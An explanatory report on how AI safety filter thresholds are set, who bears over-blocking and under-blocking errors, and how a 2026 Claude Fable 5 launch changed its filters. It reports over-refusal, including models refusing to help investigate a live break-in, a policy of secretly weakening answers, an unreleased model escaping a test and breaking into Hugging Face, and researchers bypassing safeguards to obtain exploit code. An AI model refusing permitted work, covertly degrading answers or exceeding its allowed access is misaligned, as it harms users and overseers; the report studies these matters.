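# Who should set the threshold of AI safety filters, and who should bear their errors

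## What is a filter's operating threshold, and what errors does it trade?

A safety filter is an automatic classifier that AI companies place around a model to stop dangerous uses. It checks the requests people send, the answers the model writes, or both, and it can block or redirect what it flags. Companies use filters against harms such as harassment, fraud, malicious software and help with biological weapons. Every filter stops some harmless requests and lets some harmful ones through. The operating threshold sets the trade-off between these two errors.

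### From a score to a decision

Most filters start by computing a score for each message. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple filter for models that take in images as well as text. Before the model writes anything, the filter reads internal signals that the model produces while processing the request and converts them into a probability that the request is unsafe. If the probability is at least 0.4, the threshold used in the paper, the system returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

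Other filters score several kinds of harm at once. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) present a classifier for reviewing logged conversations. It gives each message 14 scores between 0 and 1, one per category of harm, and by default flags the message if any score reaches 0.5. They advise teams to treat 0.5 as a starting point and to choose thresholds using a sample of their own conversations. OpenAI offers businesses a free moderation service that returns similar scores along with a yes-or-no flag, and lets them decide what to do with the result. It warns that businesses that set their own thresholds may have to recalibrate them when it updates the underlying model, because the same score can mean something different afterwards.

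Google lets businesses that build on its Gemini models choose a filter threshold from named settings. According to *Safety settings*, Google's guide for programmers, the filter rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. "Block few" stops only content rated high, and "block most" stops content rated low, medium or high. The rating doesn't account for how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, a sentence about a robot punching someone might get a higher probability than one about a robot slashing someone, although many people would call the slashing worse. Newer models on Google's business platform default to a method that also considers severity, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

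When a message crosses the threshold, the system may refuse it, pass it to a human reviewer, or use a fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback for biology questions. When a filter on the company's Claude Fable 5 model flags one, Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, answers instead. A mistaken flag then does less harm than a refusal would, because the user still gets an answer, but a user who needed the stronger model loses access to it for that question.

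A filter's block is also different from a refusal by the model itself, which developers train to decline some requests. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, another guide for programmers, a classifier's intervention comes with a machine-readable refusal code and can include the policy area, while the model's own refusal is ordinary text like any other answer. The person asking may not notice the difference, but the company can adjust the two separately. Yang and colleagues could move their threshold without retraining either the model or the filter, whereas changing how readily a model refuses usually takes new training or new instructions.

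*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests one classifier at a range of thresholds and sorts each prompt into one of four outcomes: the filter blocks the request, the model refuses, the filter blocks the answer, or the user gets a reply. The threshold that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was not necessarily the one that best limited harmful replies from the whole system.

### Over-blocking and under-blocking

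Over-blocking, or a false positive, means stopping or downgrading a harmless request. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless requests that the filter blocks. Under-blocking, which engineers call a false negative or a miss, means letting a harmful request or output through. The miss rate is the share of all harmful requests that get past the filter. Because the two rates have different denominators, a filter with a 1 percent false-positive rate and a 10 percent miss rate may still over-block far more often than it under-blocks, if harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones.

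Both rates depend on someone's decision about what counts as harmful. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside its filter's scope, and the scope of its biology filter includes "dual-use" work, which could serve good or bad ends. As of August 2026, this included virology, toxicology and molecular design. When a virologist developing a vaccine asks Fable 5 a professional question and gets the weaker model, the filter has worked as Anthropic intended, and the company need not count an error even though the request was harmless. Readers can therefore learn little about over-blocking from a published false-positive rate unless they know what the company included in the filter's scope.

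### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

Raising the threshold makes a filter act less often, so it stops fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through. Lowering it does the reverse. Yang and colleagues found this pattern across the range of settings they tried, but the tradeoff varied with the type of request. A dangerous image paired with innocent text was harder to tell from a safe request than the other combinations they tested, so each gain in catching those cases led to more false refusals. A single threshold can thus produce quite different miss rates for different dangers. In the Jev test, with the threshold at 0.5, the system answered 2 of 520 harmful prompts from one widely used collection and 15 of 200 from a more difficult one.

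Unlike moving the threshold, improving the classifier can reduce both errors at once, or reduce one without increasing the other, because a better classifier separates harmful from harmless messages more accurately. Ovalle and colleagues compared classifiers by setting each one's threshold so that it flagged at most 5 percent of safe requests, then measuring the share of harmful requests it caught. Iris Content Guard caught 78.6 percent, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model told to act as a classifier, caught 46.6 percent. At their default settings, the two performed almost equally on F1, a common measure that combines the accuracy of a classifier's flags with the share of harmful items it finds. DeepSeek's scores bunched near 0 and 1, so raising its threshold far enough to remove the false alarms also made it miss many real violations.

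Each classifier has a range of possible pairs of error rates, and the threshold determines which pair it gets. Better engineering changes which pairs are possible. For example, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a redesigned filter that refused fewer harmless queries than its predecessor and resisted more attacks.

Real updates often change both the classifier's accuracy and the boundary of what it blocks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very probably benign. It said the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the filter. It then rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in its tests, and Anthropic checked that the new version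 still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. But working out how much of the fall came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more permissive boundary would require each version's miss rate on the same requests.

The difference between moving the threshold and improving the classifier matters for any argument about who should be in charge. With a given classifier, raising the threshold generally helps people with harmless requests and harms potential victims of misuse, while lowering it does the opposite. A better classifier can help both groups, but somebody has to fund the research or computing power, or accept the delay.

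### Why base rates matter

The base rate is the share of requests that are harmful, and it is usually very low. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter blocks 90 of those 100 and 1 percent of the harmless requests.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

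The filter blocks 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 percent of the requests it blocks are harmful, even though it catches 90 percent of harmful requests and allows 99 percent of harmless ones.

A filter's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. It can be calculated from the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* (the share of harmful requests caught) and the false-positive rate *f*.

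precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is 0.0001, *d* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.01, which gives a precision of about 0.009. If half the requests were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of about 0.99. For half of its blocks to be correct at the original base rate, it could block only about one harmless request in 11,000.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect break-ins, because break-ins are so rare among the events they monitor. Researchers still tend to test detectors on data in which attacks are common. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of software meant to notice when an attacker has taken over an AI agent,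 a system that uses tools such as email and payment services on someone's behalf. In the test sets that included both attacks and normal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the total. Their own detector ranked a random attacked session above a random clean one about 88 percent of the time, but with attacks in 2 percent of sessions, it raised roughly 12 false alerts for every true one.

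The base rate in the worked example is 200 times lower than that 2 percent, but it is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01 percent of ChatGPT messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.05 percent contain signs of suicidal thinking. These messages come from people in distress and are not attempts at misuse, but detecting them raises the same base-rate problem. OpenAI compares it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

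A filter with low precision can still be useful. The one in the example cut the number of harmful requests reaching the model from 100 to 10. But low precision also means that small changes in the threshold affect many people. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 95 harmful requests instead of 90 and raise the false-positive rate from 1 to 2 percent. The filter would then block about 10,000 more harmless requests to catch five more harmful ones, or 2,000 for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one missed request can do and how much harm a mistaken block causes.

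### Who feels the errors

Four parties have a stake in where the threshold is set. The developer trains the model and usually builds its filters. The deployer is the business or public body that puts the model into a product or service, such as a pharmacy chain with a chatbot for customers. The user sends the requests. A third party is anyone else who suffers harm, such as a person whose bank account a fraudster empties with a model's help. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own models.

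Over-blocking affects the user first. A nurse who asks about a toxic dose gets no answer, or a worse one, and usually notices immediately. The deployer then gets complaints and loses customers, and the developer may later lose sales. Under-blocking often first harms a third party, who had no say in the filter and may never learn that an AI model was involved. Self-harm is an important exception, because the user may be the victim.

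### Setting the threshold and bearing the loss

One party can set a filter's threshold while another bears the loss from its errors. Billing is a small example. Anthropic sets the safeguards for each model and type of harm, according to *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for businesses that build on its models. A customer pays nothing for a cybersecurity request that the filter declines before any output. For a biology request declined at the same point, the customer pays the normal rate, plus the cost of the second attempt if a fallback model answers. Anthropic says charging disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it charges only in categories where it measures few false positives. It also acknowledges that beneficial life sciences work can trigger the biology filter, so a laboratory may have to pay when the filter blocks a harmless question, even though it had no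 part in setting the filter.

For larger losses, the law decides who pays. A loss stays with whoever suffered it unless a legal rule shifts it. Under negligence, a person or company is liable only if they took less than reasonable care, so the victim of a miss would have to show, for example, that the developer had set its threshold carelessly. Wagner (2012), in *Strict Liability*, defines strict liability as liability for injury or damage without fault, meaning without intention or negligence. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies a version of it to AI and other software, making manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. A safe harbour instead frees a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, which might include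 running a filter that passes a specified test.

Lawmakers can combine these rules with any choice of who controls the threshold. A public authority could set it while the developer pays for misses, or a deployer could set it while third parties bear the harm. The combination affects where the threshold is set. A developer has a reason to set it low if it must pay for every miss and loses little when it blocks harmless requests, and to set it high if it pays nothing for misses but loses customers over every mistaken block.

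## Who sets the threshold today?

For the most dangerous uses of a model, the developer sets the filter's threshold and its customers generally can't change it. For insults, sexual content or violent scenes, developers usually let deployers set it themselves. Users can rarely change a threshold, though some products let them decide what happens after a flag.

### Filters that only the developer controls

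Google builds protections into all its Gemini models against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Deployers can't modify or disable them, according to *Understand and configure safety settings*, a Google guide for app developers. Google Cloud also blocks answers that contain child sexual abuse material or sensitive personal information, whatever settings the customer has chosen. The customer receives a code showing which kind of filter blocked the answer.

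Anthropic runs fixed classifiers on its recent Claude models for areas such as malicious software and dangerous laboratory methods. A stronger model can have a stricter filter than a weaker one. The classifiers also run when a business uses the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

A business that builds on Claude can choose what happens when the classifier flags a request, but it can't make the classifier flag fewer requests. By default, the business gets a refusal. It can instead turn on fallback, which sends the request to a substitute model. The business can accept Anthropic's choice of substitute or name up to three from an approved list.

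### Settings for deployers

The Gemini filters that deployers can adjust cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to get around the filters. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, these filters are all off by default because Google considers the models safe enough without them for most purposes. Google suggests that a studio writing video game dialogue might accept more content rated dangerous than other businesses would.

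Turning a filter off on Google Cloud also turns off its scores. Another setting, available only to some customers, blocks nothing but still returns the scores, so a business can apply its own rules to them. Google doesn't update the adjustable filter on a model it has already released, so a deployer's threshold works the same way until the deployer moves to a newer model. Users of OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, may have to recalibrate their thresholds after an update.

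Microsoft's default is stricter. Its Azure cloud service, through which businesses rent OpenAI's models, checks prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft blocks anything rated medium or high unless the customer changes the setting. Unlike the Gemini API, which filters content by how likely it is to be unsafe, Azure filters it by how severe it is.

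Microsoft publishes definitions and examples for each level, so a deployer can work out whom a change would affect. One self-harm example rated low is a message from someone whose friend has died by suicide and who wants advice about their own thoughts of self-harm. The default lets that message through, but tightening the filter by one level would block it. The default can also block harmless material. Microsoft's definition of medium-severity violence includes historical references to the Holocaust that neither endorse nor glorify it, so a publisher of history textbooks might want a looser setting.

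Microsoft lets customers choose among low, medium and high thresholds, but they need its approval to turn a filter partly or fully off. In early 2025 only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones, according to its *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. An answer on Microsoft's support forum indicates that customers still needed special approval to disable the default filter as of May 2026.

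Amazon's Bedrock, a service that rents out models from several developers, also lets the deployer choose. The deployer creates a set of filters, which Amazon calls a guardrail, and picks a strength of none, low, medium or high for each category of harm. Prompts and answers can have different settings. A "high" filter on Bedrock blocks the most, whereas "block only high" on Google's Gemini blocks the least.

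### What users can change

OpenAI ties some of ChatGPT's limits to the user's age. In January 2026 it began rolling out a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The system uses signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day when it is active. OpenAI restricts material such as graphic violence and sexual role play for accounts it estimates to be under 18 and for those whose age it can't estimate with confidence. An adult who is wrongly restricted must prove their age, for instance with a selfie, to get the adult settings back.

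The age estimate also has a threshold, which determines which content limits apply. OpenAI chose the default. An adult mistaken for a teenager gives up some time and privacy to correct the error. A teenager mistaken for an adult gets the looser settings and has little reason to report it.

When a classifier flags a request in Claude's apps, the default is automatic fallback. Users can instead choose a pause, after which they can reword the message or send it to a weaker model. Neither option changes what the classifier flags.

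| Filter | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in Gemini protections | On | Google only |
| Adjustable Gemini filters | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | The deployer |
| Azure filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Block medium and high severity | The deployer, but turning them off needs Microsoft's approval |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | None until the deployer creates one | The deployer |
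| Classifiers on Claude Fable models | On | Anthropic, which loosens some of them for users it has vetted |
| ChatGPT's under-18 settings | On if OpenAI estimates that the user is under 18 or can't tell | An adult who proves their age |

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic changed the filters on Claude Fable 5 several times in the three months after its launch and explained most of the changes. On June 9, 2026, it released one model under two names. Mythos 5 was for a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations and had some filters lifted. Fable 5 was for everyone else and redirected flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. It also redirected suspected distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one.

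Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company said it redirected most biology and chemistry requests this time because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use this type of virus to deliver treatments, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's newest models beat specialized protein software, although the company hadn't trained them for the task.

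Anthropic acknowledged at launch that its filters were "stricter than would be ideal." Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, called the approach "deliberately more conservative" in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. The company's justification was that narrower filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. But most of the people who gained from the early release were not the ones the filters restricted. A programmer or a financial analyst got the new model in June, while a biologist got Opus 4.8 for most work questions.

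Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure covers all users, so a biologist can learn very little from it about how often their own work will be flagged. After a flag in Claude's apps, the rest of the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. If they do, the filter may flag the conversation again because it still contains the original request. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can lose the stronger model because of content they did not type.

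### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic also restricted the model's help with building advanced AI systems, at first without telling users. The policy was in the system card, the long technical document that accompanies a new model. Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic planned to identify requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced language models) and to "limit effectiveness" without notice.

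Users usually notice over-blocking because they see a refusal or a fallback, and they can then complain, rephrase the question or try a competitor. Anthropic had removed that advantage by deliberately weakening answers instead. A researcher who got a weakened answer might have blamed their own code or dropped a good idea.

After an outcry, the company reversed the policy by June 11, two days after the launch. It explained that making a visible safeguard robust takes time because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. It apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails*, the company accepted that Fable might refuse more queries as a result.

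Many users evidently preferred a filter that told them when it acted, even if it might err more often, so they care about more than the number of mistaken flags. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. It remains, and Anthropic's documentation links it to commercial terms that restrict the use of Claude to develop competing AI models. Anthropic also warns that harmless machine learning work can trigger the filter. Here Anthropic sets the threshold and has a business interest in blocking, apart from any concern about public safety.

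### The government steps in

The next change, which made the filters stricter, started outside Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an additional classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

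Anthropic didn't think the bypass had exposed anything unusual. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. In its view, the bypass had only let through requests in the "safety margin", which were probably harmless. It tightened the filter anyway, and acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

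Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic still built and tuned the classifier, but the government could keep the model off the market until it was satisfied, which gave it considerable influence over the threshold. Programmers with ordinary requests bore much of the burden of the stricter filter, and Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of business from its two newest models.

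### August and September

The August retraining cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic expected the change to help people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and to let health professionals use Fable 5 for more clinical tasks. It had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules. Requests for help with professional research still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

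The cybersecurity filter followed on September 1, with the release of Fable 5.1. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session on average, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This was partly because Anthropic decided to let everyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write. Fable 5.1 still redirects requests to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the version computers run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that attackers often lack the source code, so searching compiled programs is more commonly an offensive technique. The filter also redirects requests to write exploits and to do penetration testing, attacking a system to test its defences.

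Anthropic has described both percentages in more than one way. In August, it described the 85 percent as a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it described it as a reduction in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The announcement of Fable 5.1 presents the 60 percent both as fewer interventions and as fewer false positives. These measures can differ greatly. Once Anthropic permits searches of source code, for example, the filter intervenes less often even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders.

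Users' complaints probably contributed to the looser filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that the filters' interventions had been a major criticism among software developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly for this reason. Anthropic had said on launch day that it would reduce false positives, so it would likely have loosened the filters somewhat without any complaints, but the prospect of losing customers gave it a good reason to do so sooner.

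### Who pays for a blocked request

At launch, customers paid nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, sets out this rule and a discount for requests that went on to Opus 4.8. A June version of Anthropic's documentation adds that blocked requests did not count against customers' rate limits, which cap how much they can send in a given period.

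By September, Anthropic had partly reversed this and introduced the current charge for early blocks in biology, but early blocks in cybersecurity stayed free. The charge also covers early blocks involving AI development or attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Blocked requests in every category now count against rate limits.

Anthropic wants the charge to disrupt large-scale attacks on its safeguards. Someone looking for a gap in a filter might send thousands of versions of the same request, and free refusals make that search cheaper. But the charge also applies to customers who aren't attacking anything. Fable 5 costs $10 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one). If a laboratory submits 100,000 tokens of research notes and the biology classifier blocks the request immediately, the laboratory pays $1 at the standard rate, then pays again if Opus 5 answers.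 One such charge is small, but an automated system that reads thousands of papers could run up a noticeable bill.

When a filter blocks an answer partway through, Anthropic charges the customer in every category for the input and any text the model had already produced. It tells customers without a fallback to discard that text as incomplete.

Anthropic measures "low volumes of false positives" in the categories it charges for, which could mean that the classifier is accurate or that few people with harmless questions use the model for those subjects. Fable 5 was unsuitable for professional biology for a summer, so many biologists may have switched to other models. The help page for users refers instead to the lowest false-positive rates, which would be better evidence, but it doesn't give the rates.

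### What the narrower filters miss

It is much harder to find out how many harmful requests get through the narrower filters. Anthropic gave no miss rate for biology when it announced the August update.

Anthropic published more about cybersecurity. It says Fable 5.1 checks requests in two stages. A probe first monitors the model's internal signals on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. The classifiers caught essentially all of the harmful examples in Anthropic's own collection. Anthropic also tested them on real conversations about finding vulnerabilities, but it sampled these from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the sample excludes any conversations the probes missed.

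Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers also spent more than 1,000 hours looking for ways around the filters in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for the weaknesses they find. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short initial test. These results indicate how hard the filters are to defeat, but not how many harmful requests get through in an ordinary week.

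When Anthropic loosened its filters, it therefore knew far more about the harmless requests it had blocked than about the harmful ones it had let through. Blocked users complained, and the company could count its fallbacks. The pressure to tighten came from a few researchers who had looked for a weakness and from a government willing to act on what they found.

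## How often do filters err, and who is affected?

On public tests, the better filters miss about one in ten harmful prompts and flag about one in ten harmless ones. The weakest miss most of the harmful prompts or flag more than half of the harmless ones. Anthropic has reported a filter that refuses one request in 2,000 in everyday use, but that figure counts refusals, while the test figures count errors. Even when the average rate is low, the rate for people in particular jobs can be much higher.

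### Error rates on test sets

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 filters that anyone can download, from developers including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. They collected 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57 percent of them unsafe, and had four language models respond. Three other models then labelled each prompt and answer as safe or unsafe by majority vote. Human annotators rechecked 1,000 cases and mostly agreed with the labels.

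The most accurate filter on prompts, PolyGuard-8B, wrongly flagged 9.1 percent of the safe ones and missed 9.6 percent of the unsafe ones. Most filters did worse on the models' answers. The most accurate filter on answers, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, wrongly flagged 14.8 percent of the safe ones and missed 10.6 percent of the unsafe ones.

Many of the others made far more errors of one kind than the other. The table gives F1 scores, the combined measure of accuracy introduced earlier, for seven of the 18, including the highest and lowest scorers.

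| Filter | F1 on prompts (percent) | More common error |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | 91 | About equal |
| GPTSafeGuard | 87 | Misses |
| WildGuard | 86 | Misses |
| LlamaGuard-2 | 70 | False positives |
| LlamaGuard-4 | 67 | Misses |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 49 | False positives |
| LlamaGuard-1 | 40 | Misses |

The scores imply rough error rates for the two weakest filters. LlamaGuard-1, which Meta released in 2023, must have missed between 60 and 75 percent of the unsafe prompts. ShieldGemma-2B, a small Google filter, must have flagged more than half of the safe ones. Some of the misses occurred because some developers never built their filters to catch all nine kinds of risk that TRACE covers, which include reckless financial, medical and legal advice.

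Even PolyGuard's error rates would be hard to accept in real use. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example, PolyGuard would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every harmful request it caught.

### How the errors move with the threshold

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* reports both kinds of error for the same filter at different thresholds. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, where most are easy to recognise, and XSTest, which pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous.

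| | No filter | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.765 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench: harmful prompts answered | 349 of 520 | 2 of 520 | 4 of 520 |
| XSTest: harmful prompts answered | 178 of 200 | 15 of 200 | 29 of 200 |
| XSTest: harmless prompts not answered | 3 of 250 | 27 of 250 | 10 of 250 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 let through 17 more harmless prompts and 16 more harmful ones, 14 of them from XSTest. An engineer who tested only on AdvBench would have concluded that the change let through almost no additional harmful prompts. The filter gave AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98, so nearly all of them stay above any reasonable threshold. XSTest's harmful prompts averaged 0.87, and many scored close enough to the threshold that a small change in it affects whether they are blocked.

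A threshold that meets its target on one sample can also miss it on another. The researchers used 60 percent of the prompts to pick a threshold that refused at most 10 percent of harmless ones, but it refused 14 percent of the harmless prompts in the rest.

Two features of the test limit how well these numbers reflect real use. XSTest's harmless prompts are deliberately tricky, so ordinary users would see fewer mistaken blocks. And an answer to a harmful prompt is not always harmful. One of the researchers read 40 such answers from the unfiltered model and judged six safe.

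### Rates in everyday use

Developers can measure their filters on real traffic, but they usually don't know which requests were harmful. Most production figures are therefore refusal rates, which count correct and mistaken blocks together.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a filter against weapons-related requests raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a redesigned version, which scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without blocking any, a setup called a shadow deployment. The new filter would have refused 0.05 percent of them.

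In the paper's side-by-side comparison, the older type of filter refused 0.073 percent of production traffic and the new one refused 0.05 percent, a cut of about a third. The paper presents the change as a fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the 0.38 figure counts conversations, which can contain many requests. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final version, 0.036 and 0.038 percent, but the final version took less compute to run and was harder to defeat.

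The 0.05 percent of requests that the filter refused includes some it was right to refuse. If one request in 10,000 was harmful and the filter caught every one, four out of five refusals would have been mistakes. The actual proportion depends on how common harmful requests were, which the paper doesn't give.

Developers also partly choose a filter's refusal rate. For several of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. TRACE drew its harmless prompts from the same collection, and PolyGuard flagged them at about 90 times that rate. Much of the difference probably comes from scope, since Anthropic's filter screened only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

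| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 0.38 percentage points (Anthropic, 2025) | Extra refusals per conversation |
| 0.05 percent (Anthropic, 2026) | All requests refused, rightly or wrongly |
| Fewer than 5 percent (Claude Fable 5 at launch) | Sessions in which a filter triggered |
| 9.1 percent (PolyGuard-8B) | Safe test prompts flagged |
| 10.8 percent (Jev at 0.5) | Tricky harmless prompts not answered |

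Only the last two rows describe harmless requests alone, and both come from test sets.

### Who gets blocked

Suppose biologists send 1 percent of a model's requests, and its filter blocks half of theirs and nobody else's. The filter would block only 0.5 percent of all requests, but a biologist would find the product close to useless.

Filters are prone to errors in biology because harmless and harmful work can involve the same steps. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Fable 5's August update eased the problem for doctors and patients, but largely not for professional researchers.

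Security workers have a similar problem, since they study the same malicious code that attackers write. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model to help investigate the break-in, but the model refused, according to *The safety penalty*, an August 2026 post by Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a less restricted model that it could run itself, but the switch delayed its response.

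The Russian news report *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* (Antipov, 2026) identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable. It says they declined much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack almost like carrying one out.

Because the refusal slowed the response to a live break-in, it could also have exposed Hugging Face's customers to harm. Cisco Talos adds that attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them, so the delay falls mainly on defenders. It cites only one incident, gives no refusal rate, and doesn't separate a filter's blocks from the model's own refusals. But it advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse, which would produce figures by profession that developers rarely publish.

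Filters are prone to mistakes on some topics, whoever is asking. At a threshold of 0.5, the Jev filter blocked the question "What is suicide?" and another about choking an opponent in judo. In TRACE, GPTSafeGuard flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice. A filter that reacts to alarming words will tend to wrongly block people who need to use those words, such as someone worried about a suicidal friend.

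Filters' scores also differ by language. In TRACE, 17 of the 18 filters scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The exception, LlamaGuard-4, scored 69 percent in English and 57 percent in Chinese. Wu and colleagues sampled the prompts in each language separately, so the Chinese set may just have been easier. They tested no other languages, so their results don't show how well the filters work for Swahili or Bengali speakers.

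### What companies disclose about misses

Companies publish much less about harmful requests that get through. The fullest recent account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Many involved misses, because Claude had helped before Anthropic intervened. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used Claude while targeting more than 20 organisations and extracting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In another case, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack further victims.

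These cases can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because Anthropic chose them as the "most notable and novel" it had found and says they aren't typical. It found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of distillation. Those models' stricter filters may explain this, but Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months by the end of August, and investigators may have missed some misuse.

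It can be hard to tell whether a block was correct. In one case from Anthropic's report, its systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it more dangerous. The company acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines and treatments, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC7. Anthropic counts the block as a success, but a scientist with a legitimate project might call it a false positive.

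Some disclosures count only what a company caught, so readers can't tell from them how much it missed. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Most came from matching files against known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones.

### The contractor gap

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a gap in filter coverage that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons filters didn't block anything on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic said many of those vendors couldn't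 have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it worries about.

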